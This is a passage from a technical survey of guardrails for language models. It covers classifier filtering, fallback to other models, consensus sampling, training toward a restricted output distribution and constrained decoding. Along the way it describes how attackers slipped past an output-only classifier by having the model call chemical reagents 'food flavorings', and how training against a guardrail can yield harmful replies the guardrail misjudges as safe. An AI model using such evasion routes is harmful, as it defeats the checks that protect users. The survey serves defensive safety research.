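Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures for two generations of its guardrail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first, a set of classifiers that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. For example, the rules permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons agents. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

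*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor, which works in two stages. While the model writes, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and turns it into a harm score. This adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. If the score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

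The team ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, as a shadow deployment, a trial that doesn't affect what users receive. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. That many false alarms are acceptable in a first stage that uses little compute, because an alarm leads to a closer look instead of a block.

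Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1 percent extra computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic and a refusal rate 87 percent lower than the first generation's. The reduction in computation is better supported than the reduction in refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, not 0.38 percent. Two intermediate designs without the probe refused slightly less than the final system, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent. The final system did best against attackers, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

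The successor also shows why G needs the prompt as well as the reply. Attackers had prompted the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made its replies look harmless to a classifier that received only the output. The new classifiers score each reply together with its prompt. They also run during generation, and a single flag blocks the rest of the reply, so a complete reply is accepted only if its score stays below the threshold throughout.

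In the notation used here, this is block-and-refuse with N = 1, and the average of 1 − Z over the traffic is 0.0005. Whether a second draft would help depends on how Z varies across prompts. If every prompt had Z = 0.9995, one redraft would cut refusals from one in 2,000 to one in four million. If one prompt in 2,000 had Z = 0 and the rest had Z = 1, redrafting would not reduce refusals.

### Switching to another model

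For its newer models, Anthropic lets developers send a blocked request to a different model instead of redrafting with the same one. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer who has not set up this fallback receives a response marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it, and should discard any partial text. The developer can name up to three fallback models, which the system tries in order. If they all decline, the user gets the last one's refusal.

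After a switch, the system sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour because, according to Anthropic, the original model's attempt "would predictably be declined again on every turn". This suggests that Z is close to zero for many of these conversations. If so, more drafts from the original model would mostly be wasted.

Suppose the original model gets one draft, with acceptance probability Z₁, and the fallback model gets one draft, with acceptance probability Z₂. The output is a mixture of the original model's restricted distribution with weight Z₁, the fallback model's restricted distribution with weight (1 − Z₁)Z₂, and the refusal with weight (1 − Z₁)(1 − Z₂). In the two-sentence example, suppose the fallback model always opens with A and writes an acceptable ending with probability 0.8. The system returns A with probability 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8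 = 0.45, B with probability 0.45, and a refusal with probability 0.1. The fallback reduces the probability of refusal from 0.5 to 0.1, but it also makes A as common as B.

Streaming complicates this further because, if a classifier stops a reply that the user is already reading, the fallback model continues from the partial text. One model then writes the beginning and another writes the ending, so the full reply need not follow either model's restricted distribution or any mixture of the two. Without streaming, the system discards the partial text and the fallback model starts over.

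The two models can also have different guardrails, since Anthropic sets safeguards according to what each model can do. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The user can therefore receive a reply that the first model's guardrail would have rejected, if it comes from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous in that field. The user sees a notice of any switch. If a user tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system blocks the request instead of sending it to another model.

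How often fallback happens depends heavily on where the developer draws the boundary. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and that it had tuned them conservatively. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch to release the model for other uses without waiting for a more precise classifier. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5, which was measured per exchange rather than per session, on a guardrail for a narrower set of dangers.

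Fallback can also mislead people testing a model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators who wanted only Fable 5's results had to search the logs and remove the tasks Opus 4.8 had answered.

### Abstaining when models disagree

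Fallback relies on a guardrail to detect a bad reply. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers harms that no inspection of the output can reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. Its method uses several models and returns an output only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it, and otherwise abstains.

The operator chooses how many of the k models, s, to treat as safe, without having to know which ones. In each round, the system picks a model at random, draws a text from it, and computes the text's probability under every model. It accepts the text with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. For example, with three models and s = 2, if a text's probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 9, the two averages are in the ratio 1.5 to 4, so the system accepts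 the text with probability 0.375. If only one of the three models could have produced the text, the two lowest probabilities are zero and the system never accepts it.

The system abstains after R failed rounds. Kalai and colleagues prove that this happens with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the chance that one round succeeds, and that the output otherwise follows their target distribution exactly. The abstention probability has the same form as q_N, with a vote among models in place of the guardrail. They also prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. If that average is one in a million, the risk with ten rounds is at most one in 100,000.

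In a small test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37 percent of the prompts with one round and on none with four. Kalai and colleagues present this as a sanity check, because the unsafe source was deterministic and was not designed to imitate the others. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe outputs could still be as high as 12 percent.

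The main obstacle is that even harmless language models may rarely agree on long texts. Their agreement is measured by their overlap, which is the sum, over all texts, of the lowest probability that any of the models gives each text. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, and it takes 44 rounds to bring that bound below 1 percent. The bound on risk is then 44 times the safe models' average risk. For long replies, the overlap can shrink exponentially with length, and the system would then abstain almost every time. The method also offers little protection against attacks that work on most models at once.

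*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method so that it abstains less often. The system stores the texts it rejects, and after the last round it flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of those that came closest to passing. With a 0/1 guardrail, the same step would sometimes give the user a reply the guardrail had rejected.

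## Training a model towards the restricted distribution

Rejection sampling takes 1/Z drafts on average for every reply, so a system that handles many similar requests repeatedly discards the same kinds of drafts. Training could replace most of this repeated computation with a one-time computation. The developer adjusts the model's weights until its first draft usually passes the guardrail and, ideally, the model gives each reply the same probability as p_G does. Training can bring a model much closer to p_G, but in general the model does not match it exactly.

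### Why rejected texts stay possible

The simplest method is to sample many texts from the model, delete those the guardrail rejects, and fine-tune the model (continue its training) on the rest. Kim and colleagues consider a guardrail that rejects any text containing the token "bad". The fine-tuned model writes "bad" less often, but the softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the model can still produce every text it could before. Training on rewards or on pairs of better and worse replies has the same limitation. Fine-tuning on accepted texts also teaches avoidance slowly, because the training set has no examples of the forbidden token marked as wrong.

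Even a low rate of rejected replies matters in a large service. If training reduces the rate to one in 10,000, a service that generates ten million replies a day still produces 1,000 that the guardrail rejects.

### The impossibility theorem

Some models can produce exact zeros, for instance by blocking tokens, but they may still be unable to match p_G. A model or filter is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length, as is true of all standard language models. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there are an efficient autoregressive model and an efficient 0/1 filter whose p_G no efficient autoregressive model can match.

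The proof uses texts that contain a logic puzzle, a # sign and a proposed solution. One of their examples, slightly rewritten, is

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃) # 1 1 0

The digits set x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ to false, which makes both brackets true, so the solution is valid. The digits 0 1 0 would make the first bracket false, so that solution fails. The original model gives positive probability to every puzzle followed by every candidate solution. The filter accepts a text if it has the right format and the solution is valid, both of which are quick to check. Under p_G, a puzzle therefore has positive probability exactly when it has a valid solution.

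Suppose an efficient autoregressive model had the same distribution as p_G. We could then test whether a puzzle has a solution by feeding the model the puzzle up to the # sign and multiplying the next-token probabilities. The product would be positive if a solution exists and zero otherwise. This would be a fast test for an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, and such a test exists only if P = NP.

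The obstacle is that an autoregressive model has to commit to the puzzle before it reaches the solution. Rejection sampling writes the whole text before checking it, so it can sample from the same p_G whenever Z is not too small. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a similar example with texts that state the prime factors of a large number. A program that can write the text in any order can pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor a number already on the page, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large numbers.

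This is a worst-case result. Some pairs of model and filter are impossible to match exactly, but the result does not establish that a chatbot and a harm guardrail form such a pair. The proof also depends on telling an exact zero from a tiny positive number, so it does not rule out very good approximations. An exact match is sometimes easy. For example, if the filter requires a fixed opening, a model that starts from that opening and continues as usual has exactly the distribution p_G. Pachet and Roy point out that exact sampling is also possible under several kinds of constraint for models in which each token depends only on the one before it.

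### Training first, rejecting afterwards

Since training alone leaves rejected texts possible, Kim and colleagues combine it with rejection sampling in a method called GUARD. They train a model a′ to approximate p_G, then draw complete texts from a′ until one passes the filter. If Z′ is the acceptance rate of a′, the output has the distribution

g′(y) = a′(y) G(y) / Z′

with the prompt left out of the notation. Every output passes the filter, but g′ equals p_G only if a′ has the right proportions among accepted texts.

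One equation connects the speed of this method to its accuracy. On accepted texts a′ equals Z′ times g′, so

log(p_G(y)/a′(y)) = log(p_G(y)/g′(y)) − log Z′

Averaging both sides over texts drawn from p_G, all of which are accepted, gives

KL(p_G‖a′) = KL(p_G‖g′) − log Z′

The left side is the distance from the target to the trained model. On the right, KL(p_G‖g′) is the distortion that remains after filtering, and −log Z′ increases with the number of drafts needed per accepted output. Neither term can be negative, so each is at most as large as the left side. If training reduces the left side to 1, for example, the acceptance rate is at least e⁻¹, or about 37 percent, and the remaining distortion is at most 1.

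In the two-sentence example, the target opens with A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. Suppose one trained model opens with A and B equally often and writes an acceptable ending 90% of the time. A second trained model opens with A 20% of the time, and its endings are acceptable 40% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

| Model used for drafts | Accepted A | Accepted B | Acceptance rate | Cost, −log Z′ | Distortion, KL(p_G‖g′) | Sum, KL(p_G‖a′) |
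|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| First trained model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Second trained model | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |

The first trained model has the highest acceptance rate, but after filtering it returns A half the time instead of a tenth. The second passes slightly less often but returns A and B in exactly the right proportions. An operator who looked only at the acceptance rate would wrongly choose the first. The table also shows that a lower sum does not always mean less distortion, since the original model has none. Training trades an exact match for speed, and the equation limits how far the result can be from exact.

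### Three ways to obtain the trained model

Kim and colleagues compared three ways to obtain a′. Prompting, which takes the least compute, adds an instruction such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'" and leaves the weights unchanged.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer samples texts from the original model, keeps those the guardrail accepts, and trains a′ to give them high probability. This reduces KL(p_G‖a′) because the accepted texts are samples from p_G. However, if the guardrail accepts only 0.23 percent of texts, sampling 800,000 leaves about 1,840 to train on.

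The third method, distributional policy gradient, samples texts from a′ while a′ is still training. Rejected texts have no effect on the weights. Training raises the probability of each accepted text with a strength proportional to p_G(y)/a′(y), so a text that a′ produces a third as often as p_G does counts three times. This also reduces KL(p_G‖a′), and training speeds up as a′ improves because more drafts pass. Very few pass early on, so Kim and colleagues added a warm start, fine-tuning the model on accepted texts from 10,000 prompted drafts before switching to the policy gradient.

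### What the experiments found

In the required-word task, Gemma-2B had to write 30-token texts containing "amazing". GUARD with the warm start raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, so the average number of drafts per accepted text fell from about 435 to 2.4. The training budget was 800,000 drafts, which the trained model would save after producing roughly 1,850 accepted texts, not counting the computation needed to update the weights.

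The distortion KL(p_G‖g′) was 0.633, or about 0.02 per token over 30 tokens. Kim and colleagues describe this as minimal, but it is larger than the 0.37 of the first trained model in the table, so some trait of the texts could have shifted noticeably.

They also tried a sampler that needs no training and whose outputs always pass. It lets the model write 29 tokens and, if "amazing" has not appeared by then, adds it as the last token. Its divergence from p_G was 6.06, close to the original model's −log 0.0023 = 6.07, because any text with the word in its first 29 tokens keeps its original probability, which is about 435 times lower than its probability under p_G. The sampler puts nearly all the remaining probability on texts that end abruptly with "amazing".

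In the happy-ending task, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short everyday stories continued five unhappy openings. The acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306, so the average number of drafts needed for each accepted continuation fell from 200 to about 3.3.

In both experiments, supervised fine-tuning stopped improving after a while and the policy gradient overtook it. In the required-word task, the warm-start version was faster and closer to p_G than every fine-tuned model tested. Prompting raised the acceptance rate without any training but moved the output far from p_G. The diversity measurements cover prompting and the policy gradient, but not fine-tuning. The two measures are the overlap in wording within a set of 100 outputs (Self-BLEU, here for runs of five words) and the average similarity in meaning between pairs of outputs. Lower values mean more variety.

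| Task | Measure | p_G | Policy gradient, filtered | Prompting, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required word | Overlap in wording | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.156 |
| Required word | Similarity in meaning | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |
| Happy ending | Overlap in wording | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.554 |
| Happy ending | Similarity in meaning | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

The policy gradient nearly matches the variety of p_G in both tasks. Prompting produces almost five times as much overlap in wording in the first task and about 1.6 times as much in the second.

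Neither task was a safety task. Kim and colleagues suggest that GUARD could enforce safety rules and resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but they did not test either. One experiment used no prompt and the other used five openings, whereas a chatbot's a′ would have to be close to p_G on an enormous range of prompts. There are also fewer drafts to avoid with a harm guardrail, since Z is usually near one on ordinary prompts and a single draft is enough. Training could noticeably reduce the number of drafts only on prompts where the original model often fails.

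### Correcting the trained model's proportions

An operator can remove some of the remaining distortion by also rejecting some acceptable drafts. Under quasi-rejection sampling, which Kim and colleagues tested as an extension, a draft passes with probability

min(1, p_G(y) / (β a′(y)))

where β is a constant that the operator chooses. Texts that a′ writes too often then pass less often. A very small β gives back plain GUARD, and the result is exactly p_G once β is at least as large as the highest value of p_G(y)/a′(y).

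For the first trained model in the table, the ratio p_G/a′ is 0.22 for accepted A and 2 for accepted B. With β = 2, accepted B always passes and accepted A passes one time in nine. Multiplying a′ by these pass rates gives 0.05 for A and 0.45 for B, which is p_G after rescaling. But the acceptance rate falls to 0.5, the same as with the original model, so the full correction cancels the gain from training. For the second trained model, the two ratios are equal and the correction rejects nothing extra.

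Kim and colleagues measured this trade-off in the required-word task, starting from a deliberately poor a′ with a distortion of about 2. They used a rough measure of distortion based only on where "amazing" appears in the text. Halving it took 1.36 times as many drafts, and cutting it to a tenth took almost ten times as many. Independent Metropolis–Hastings, which starts from an accepted text and repeatedly either keeps it or swaps it for another, needed 10 and 50 times as many for the same reductions.

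### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Most developers who train a model against a classifier use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes texts, each text y receives a reward r(y), and training adjusts the model's weights to increase the average reward. If the reward is the 0/1 verdict, the average reward is the acceptance rate. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the training signal then depends only on whether a text is accepted, not on how the model spreads its probability among accepted texts. A model that always returns the same accepted sentence therefore gets the maximum average reward, as does p_G. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximising reward alone makes the model collapse onto a narrow set of outputs.

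The usual remedy is the KL penalty introduced earlier, with which the trained distribution q maximises

E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q‖p)

where E_q is the average over texts drawn from q, and β is again the strength of the penalty. For any reward r, the solution is

π_β(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z_β

where Z_β makes the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Replacing p(y) e^(r(y)/β) by Z_β π_β(y) turns the objective into

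−β KL(q‖π_β) + β log Z_β

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is highest, at zero, when q = π_β.

With a 0/1 reward, this is the target described earlier. Its share of rejected texts is

(1 − Z) / (1 − Z + Z e^(1/β))

which goes to zero as β does, leaving p_G. Holding the share of rejected texts to one in a million requires a β of about 0.072 when Z = 0.5, and about 0.048 when Z = 0.001. At β = 0 exactly, the penalty is gone and all distributions over accepted texts are again tied.

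*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this limit but adds that KL(π_β‖p_G) is infinite for every positive β, because π_β always gives rejected texts some probability and p_G gives them none. KL(p_G‖π_β), which GUARD uses, does shrink to zero. In theory, the two methods combine well because π_β keeps the original ratios among accepted texts, so drawing from it until one passes gives exactly p_G at any positive β. With Z = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this would take about 1.05 drafts on average instead of 1,000.

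In practice, training does not reach π_β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that models trained on 0/1 rewards are more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but sometimes solve fewer problems than the original model when given many attempts. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) attributes the lost variety to the direction of the divergence that reinforcement learning minimises, together with the limits on what the network can represent, rather than to the target.

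In the two-sentence example, a model that always writes the accepted B reply has KL(q‖p_G) = −log 0.9, or about 0.11, because everything it writes is also likely under p_G. KL(p_G‖q) is infinite, because the model never writes the accepted A reply. Training that minimises KL(q‖p_G) therefore does little to recover the A reply. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* proposes a family of divergences that lie between the two directions, so that a developer can trade first-attempt accuracy against variety. Its evidence comes mainly from formal mathematical proofs, where a program can check every answer with certainty.

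### Training near the guardrail's boundary

A harm guardrail is less reliable than a proof checker, so training against it can also teach the model to write texts that the guardrail misjudges. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) argues that training a model to avoid rejection pushes its outputs towards the guardrail's threshold. Near the threshold, classifiers more often accept harmful texts and reject harmless ones. The restricted distribution itself doesn't favour texts near the threshold, because it raises the probability of every accepted text by the same factor. Training might still favour them, because a small change that takes a text just across the threshold already earns the full reward.

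Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards distance from the threshold. Let t be the guardrail's score for how unsafe a reply is. Showing a reply becomes less valuable as t rises, and blocking it becomes more valuable. If the threshold is set where the two values are equal, the system as a whole does worst at the threshold and no worse as scores move away from it. If showing is worth 1 − t and blocking is worth t, for example, the better choice is worth 0.5 at t = 0.5, but 0.9 at either t = 0.1 or t = 0.9. The training reward is

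R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |t(x,y) − 0.5|

where u comes from a reward model, a separate network that rates how useful a reply is. A clearly unsafe reply earns as much from the second term as a clearly safe one, because the guardrail can easily block it. Boundary Guidance thus does not aim at p_G. It favours some accepted replies over others and can even make rejected drafts more common.

Ball and Haupt trained three Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-9B on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. Replies had at most 96 tokens, and Llama Guard 2 supplied t. Ball and Haupt also trained versions on the reward model alone, without the boundary term. GPT-4.1 graded the output of the whole system for harm from 0 to 3 and for helpfulness from 1 to 4, with a blocked reply counting as harmless and unhelpful.

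| Model | Harm: original | Harm: reward model only | Harm: Boundary Guidance | Helpfulness: original | Helpfulness: reward model only | Helpfulness: Boundary Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.38 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.65 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.79 | 2.71 |

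Boundary Guidance reduced harm in all four models compared with the originals, with little or no loss of helpfulness. But the reward model alone did about as well on the three Qwen models, so Gemma was the only model that the boundary term clearly helped. Training did move scores away from the threshold. On jailbreak prompts, the share of scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80–93 percent to at least 97 percent.

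Training on the boundary term alone worked about as well for the three larger models, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything. The results also depend on the training algorithm and the grader. Training the 7B model with a different reinforcement learning algorithm did not significantly change its scores. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models trained on the boundary term alone, only the largest improved on both measures, and the other three became less helpful. Each figure comes from a single training run.

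Ball and Haupt motivate the method by arguing that a model trained simply to avoid rejection would produce outputs that gather near the threshold, but none of these experiments tests this. They also warn that the method could increase harmful outputs that the guardrail confidently scores as safe, since these are far from the threshold too.

One variant shows the danger of relying on the guardrail to catch harmful replies. For prompts that a classifier marked as unsafe, Ball and Haupt rewarded more obviously unsafe replies so that the guardrail could block them more easily. The guardrail blocked 305 of the 14B model's replies, up from 33, but enough harmful replies still passed that the model's average harm score nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27.

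## Filtering and reweighting tokens at each step

Redrafting and training both rely on the guardrail's verdicts on complete replies. A system can also intervene while the model is writing, by changing the next-token probabilities before sampling each token. This produces a reply in one pass without changing the model's weights. However, the resulting distribution is usually not p_G, because the right probability for a token depends on how the rest of the reply is likely to turn out.

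### Masking as a change to the logits

Token masking sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero and rescales the others. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) add 0 to the logit of each allowed token and −∞ to the logit of each forbidden one. Since e^(−∞) is zero, the softmax gives forbidden tokens no probability. The three tokens from the first section have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the mask forbids the first, the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27, their old probabilities divided by their total of about 0.33.

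The system also needs a rule for which tokens to allow. For strict formats such as JSON, a standard notation for structured data, a parser can supply this rule. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, which reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the format permits next. The parser permits the end token only when the text is complete, so any output that ends with that token is valid. Output that reaches a length limit first may be incomplete.

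Masking requires access to the model's next-token distribution, which services such as OpenAI's did not provide at the time of that paper. Providers can apply the mask themselves, and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as widely deployed in commercial services.

### One constant per step

Let h be the prefix, with the prompt left out of the notation, and let α(h) be the total probability that the model gives to allowed next tokens after h. Reddy and colleagues call α(h) the feasible mass. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by α(h), so a complete text y has the probability

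q(y) = p(y) / [α(h₁) × α(h₂) × … × α(h_T)]

where h₁ to h_T are the prefixes on the way to y. The restricted distribution divides every accepted text by the same Z. Masking divides each text by a product that depends on its own path, so it can change the ratios between accepted texts.

If each sentence in the two-sentence example counts as one token, α is 1 at the first step because both openings are allowed. At the second step, α is the probability of the acceptable sentence, which is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Masking gives the accepted A reply a probability of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 and the accepted B reply 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, whereas p_G gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Masking makes every reply that opens with A acceptable, even though only one in ten of them would be acceptable without it.

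Reddy and colleagues show that the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the model is the sum of log(1/α) along the path, averaged over masked texts. They call this sum a "projection tax". In the example, it is log 10 = 2.30 for A and log(1/0.9) = 0.11 for B. The average is 1.20, the same as the figure given earlier for the distribution that keeps A and B at even odds, because masking produces that distribution.

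Masking can still match p_G when the feasible mass is low. If every valid text must open with a bracket that the model would write one time in 1,000, α is 0.001 at that step for all of them, and the ratios between their probabilities do not change. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object with the answer. With masking, it answered 27 instead of 14. The object opens the same way for every answer, so p_G would probably have given much the same result. The more likely problem is that the format leaves the model no room to work out the solution.

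Their remedy is to have the model write a draft without masking, add that draft to the prompt, and then generate the answer with masking. For a one-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 15.2 to 39.0 percent. But the gain comes from changing the prompt, and therefore p and p_G, and the second pass still uses ordinary masking.

### How far masking can be from conditioning

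Alpay and Senturk prove that masked decoding and conditioning differ in general, using a model that writes only the letters "a" and "b". The valid texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "b" with probability 0.4. After an initial "a", it stops with probability 0.1, and after an initial "b", it writes "a" with probability 0.01 and then stops. So it produces "a" with probability 0.06 and "ba" with probability 0.004. Conditioning gives "ba" a probability of 0.004/0.064 = 0.0625, while masking gives it 0.4, because both first letters are allowed and the mask forces a valid ending after either.

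*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example in which the model writes five binary digits at random. Every string that starts with 1 is valid, but 00000 is the only valid string that starts with 0. Each of the 17 valid strings has probability 1/17 under p_G, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

The difference can be almost as large with a real model. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write balanced strings of brackets, 16 symbols long and nested at most three deep. The total variation distance between the masked and conditioned distributions was 0.996, out of a maximum of 1. Without the mask, the model would have written a valid string about once in ten million attempts. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

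### The exact next-token rule

The value function V(h) is the probability that the original model, continuing from prefix h, ends in an accepted output. V equals Z(x) before the model has written anything and the verdict G once the reply is finished. For an unfinished reply, V is one minus the risk that Huang and colleagues estimate in *ProbGuard*.

Write p(h) for the product of the token probabilities in the prefix, and hw for the prefix with the token w added. Accepted replies that begin with h have a total probability of p(h) V(h) under the model. Accepted replies that begin with hw have a total of p(h) p(w|h) V(hw). Dividing this by p(h) V(h) gives the next-token probability under p_G:

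p_G(w|h) = p(w|h) × V(hw) / V(h)

In the example, V is 0.5 before the first sentence, 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The rule gives A a probability of 0.5 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.1 and B a probability of 0.5 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.9. After either opening, the acceptable ending has V = 1 and the other has V = 0, so the rule always picks the acceptable one. Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a reply cancels the intermediate values of V and leaves p(y) G(y)/Z, the definition of p_G.

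Probability theorists call this rule a Doob h-transform. In work on output formats, Alpay and Senturk call V the survival probability, Nie and colleagues call it future validity, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses an earlier term, "expected future grammaticality".

The exact rule amounts to adding log V(hw) to each token's logit. Masking adds 0 to the logit of every token that can still lead to a valid text, which Nie and colleagues describe as setting V to 1. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking matches the exact rule at a prefix only if all the allowed tokens have the same V, in which case the common factor cancels in the rescaling.

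They also show that if Γ is the largest V among the allowed tokens divided by the smallest, the KL divergence of the masked next-token distribution from the exact one is at most log Γ. At the first sentence of the example, Γ is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the bound is 2.20, while the true divergence is 0.51. The bound guarantees that the two distributions are close when all allowed tokens have similar values of V, but it can greatly overstate the difference when they do not.

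### Why the value function is hard to know

V(h) is the total probability of all accepted continuations. At the start of a reply it equals Z, so it is as hard to compute as Z. Nie and colleagues prove that computing V exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, the kind of rules that define most programming languages, even if the model draws every token from the same distribution.

For a harm guardrail, no parser can list the tokens that still permit an accepted reply. With an unmodified softmax, nearly every prefix has some acceptable continuation. For example, a reply that starts to explain how to make a poison can still stop and decline. Masking alone would therefore do almost nothing until a token was about to make rejection certain. Masking a list of banned words is easy, but that is a different and much cruder guardrail.

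The system could estimate V by sampling continuations, as Huang and colleagues did, but it would have to generate a lot of text. With 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens for each of 40 candidates, it could generate up to 327,680 tokens to choose a single one. The standard error of each estimate would still be about 0.125 when V is 0.5.

Small errors in estimating V matter most when acceptance is rare. Suppose every estimate is within δ of the true V, and let V̄ be the average V of the next token under masking. Nie and colleagues prove that if δ is smaller than V̄, the total variation distance from the exact next-token distribution is at most δ/(V̄ − δ). This bound is about 0.11 when V̄ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. When V̄ = 0.01, an error of only 0.005 raises it to 1, the largest value the distance can take.

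For strict formats, Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict V from the parser's state and the candidate token, then add the logarithm of the prediction to the masked logits. On average, this reduced the KL divergence from the target to between a fifth and a quarter of that under masking alone, with at most 1.25 times the running time. Other methods reduce the bias by going back over text already written, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the resulting trade-off between speed and accuracy. There is no parser for harm, but a predictor of V can use the language model's internal activations as input instead.

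### Dropping tokens with low value

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of V as a filter. At each step, the system forbids every token w for which the estimated V(hw) is below a threshold c, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the model's own next-token distribution among all those that avoid the forbidden tokens. The argument is the same as for p_G, but it applies only to single steps, not to whole replies.

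If V were known exactly, every prefix the filter could reach would have at least probability c of ending acceptably, even if the system then switched the filter off and let the original model finish. Leaving the filter on cannot reduce this probability, because V(h) is the average of V over the next tokens, and removing tokens whose V is below c does not lower an average that is already at least c.

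If V is exact and c is above zero, every reply the filter completes will pass the guardrail, which is a stronger result than the floor. This is because a finished reply has a V of 0 or 1, so the filter blocks any token that would complete a rejected reply. In practice V is an estimate, so neither the floor nor this stronger result is certain.

Even with exact values, the filter does not sample from p_G. At c = 0.5 in the two-sentence example, A has V = 0.1, so the filter excludes it and always returns the accepted B reply. Under p_G, A has a probability of 0.1. Lowering c to 0.1 or less admits A, but then the filter is the same as masking and gives A a probability of 0.5. If c is above 0.9, the filter excludes both openings. No threshold reproduces p_G, because the filter either keeps or excludes each token, whereas the exact rule scales each token's probability by its value.

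To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary, Einbinder and colleagues draw one token from the model and keep it if its estimated V reaches c. Otherwise they draw 39 more and keep the first that passes. If all 40 fail, they use the one with the highest estimate, which is still below c, so the safety floor would not hold even if the estimates were exact.

### Limiting unnecessary interventions

The filter can change a reply that would have been safe anyway, because V may dip below c and later recover. For a single prompt, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filter interferes with at most a fraction

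[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − Z) / Z]

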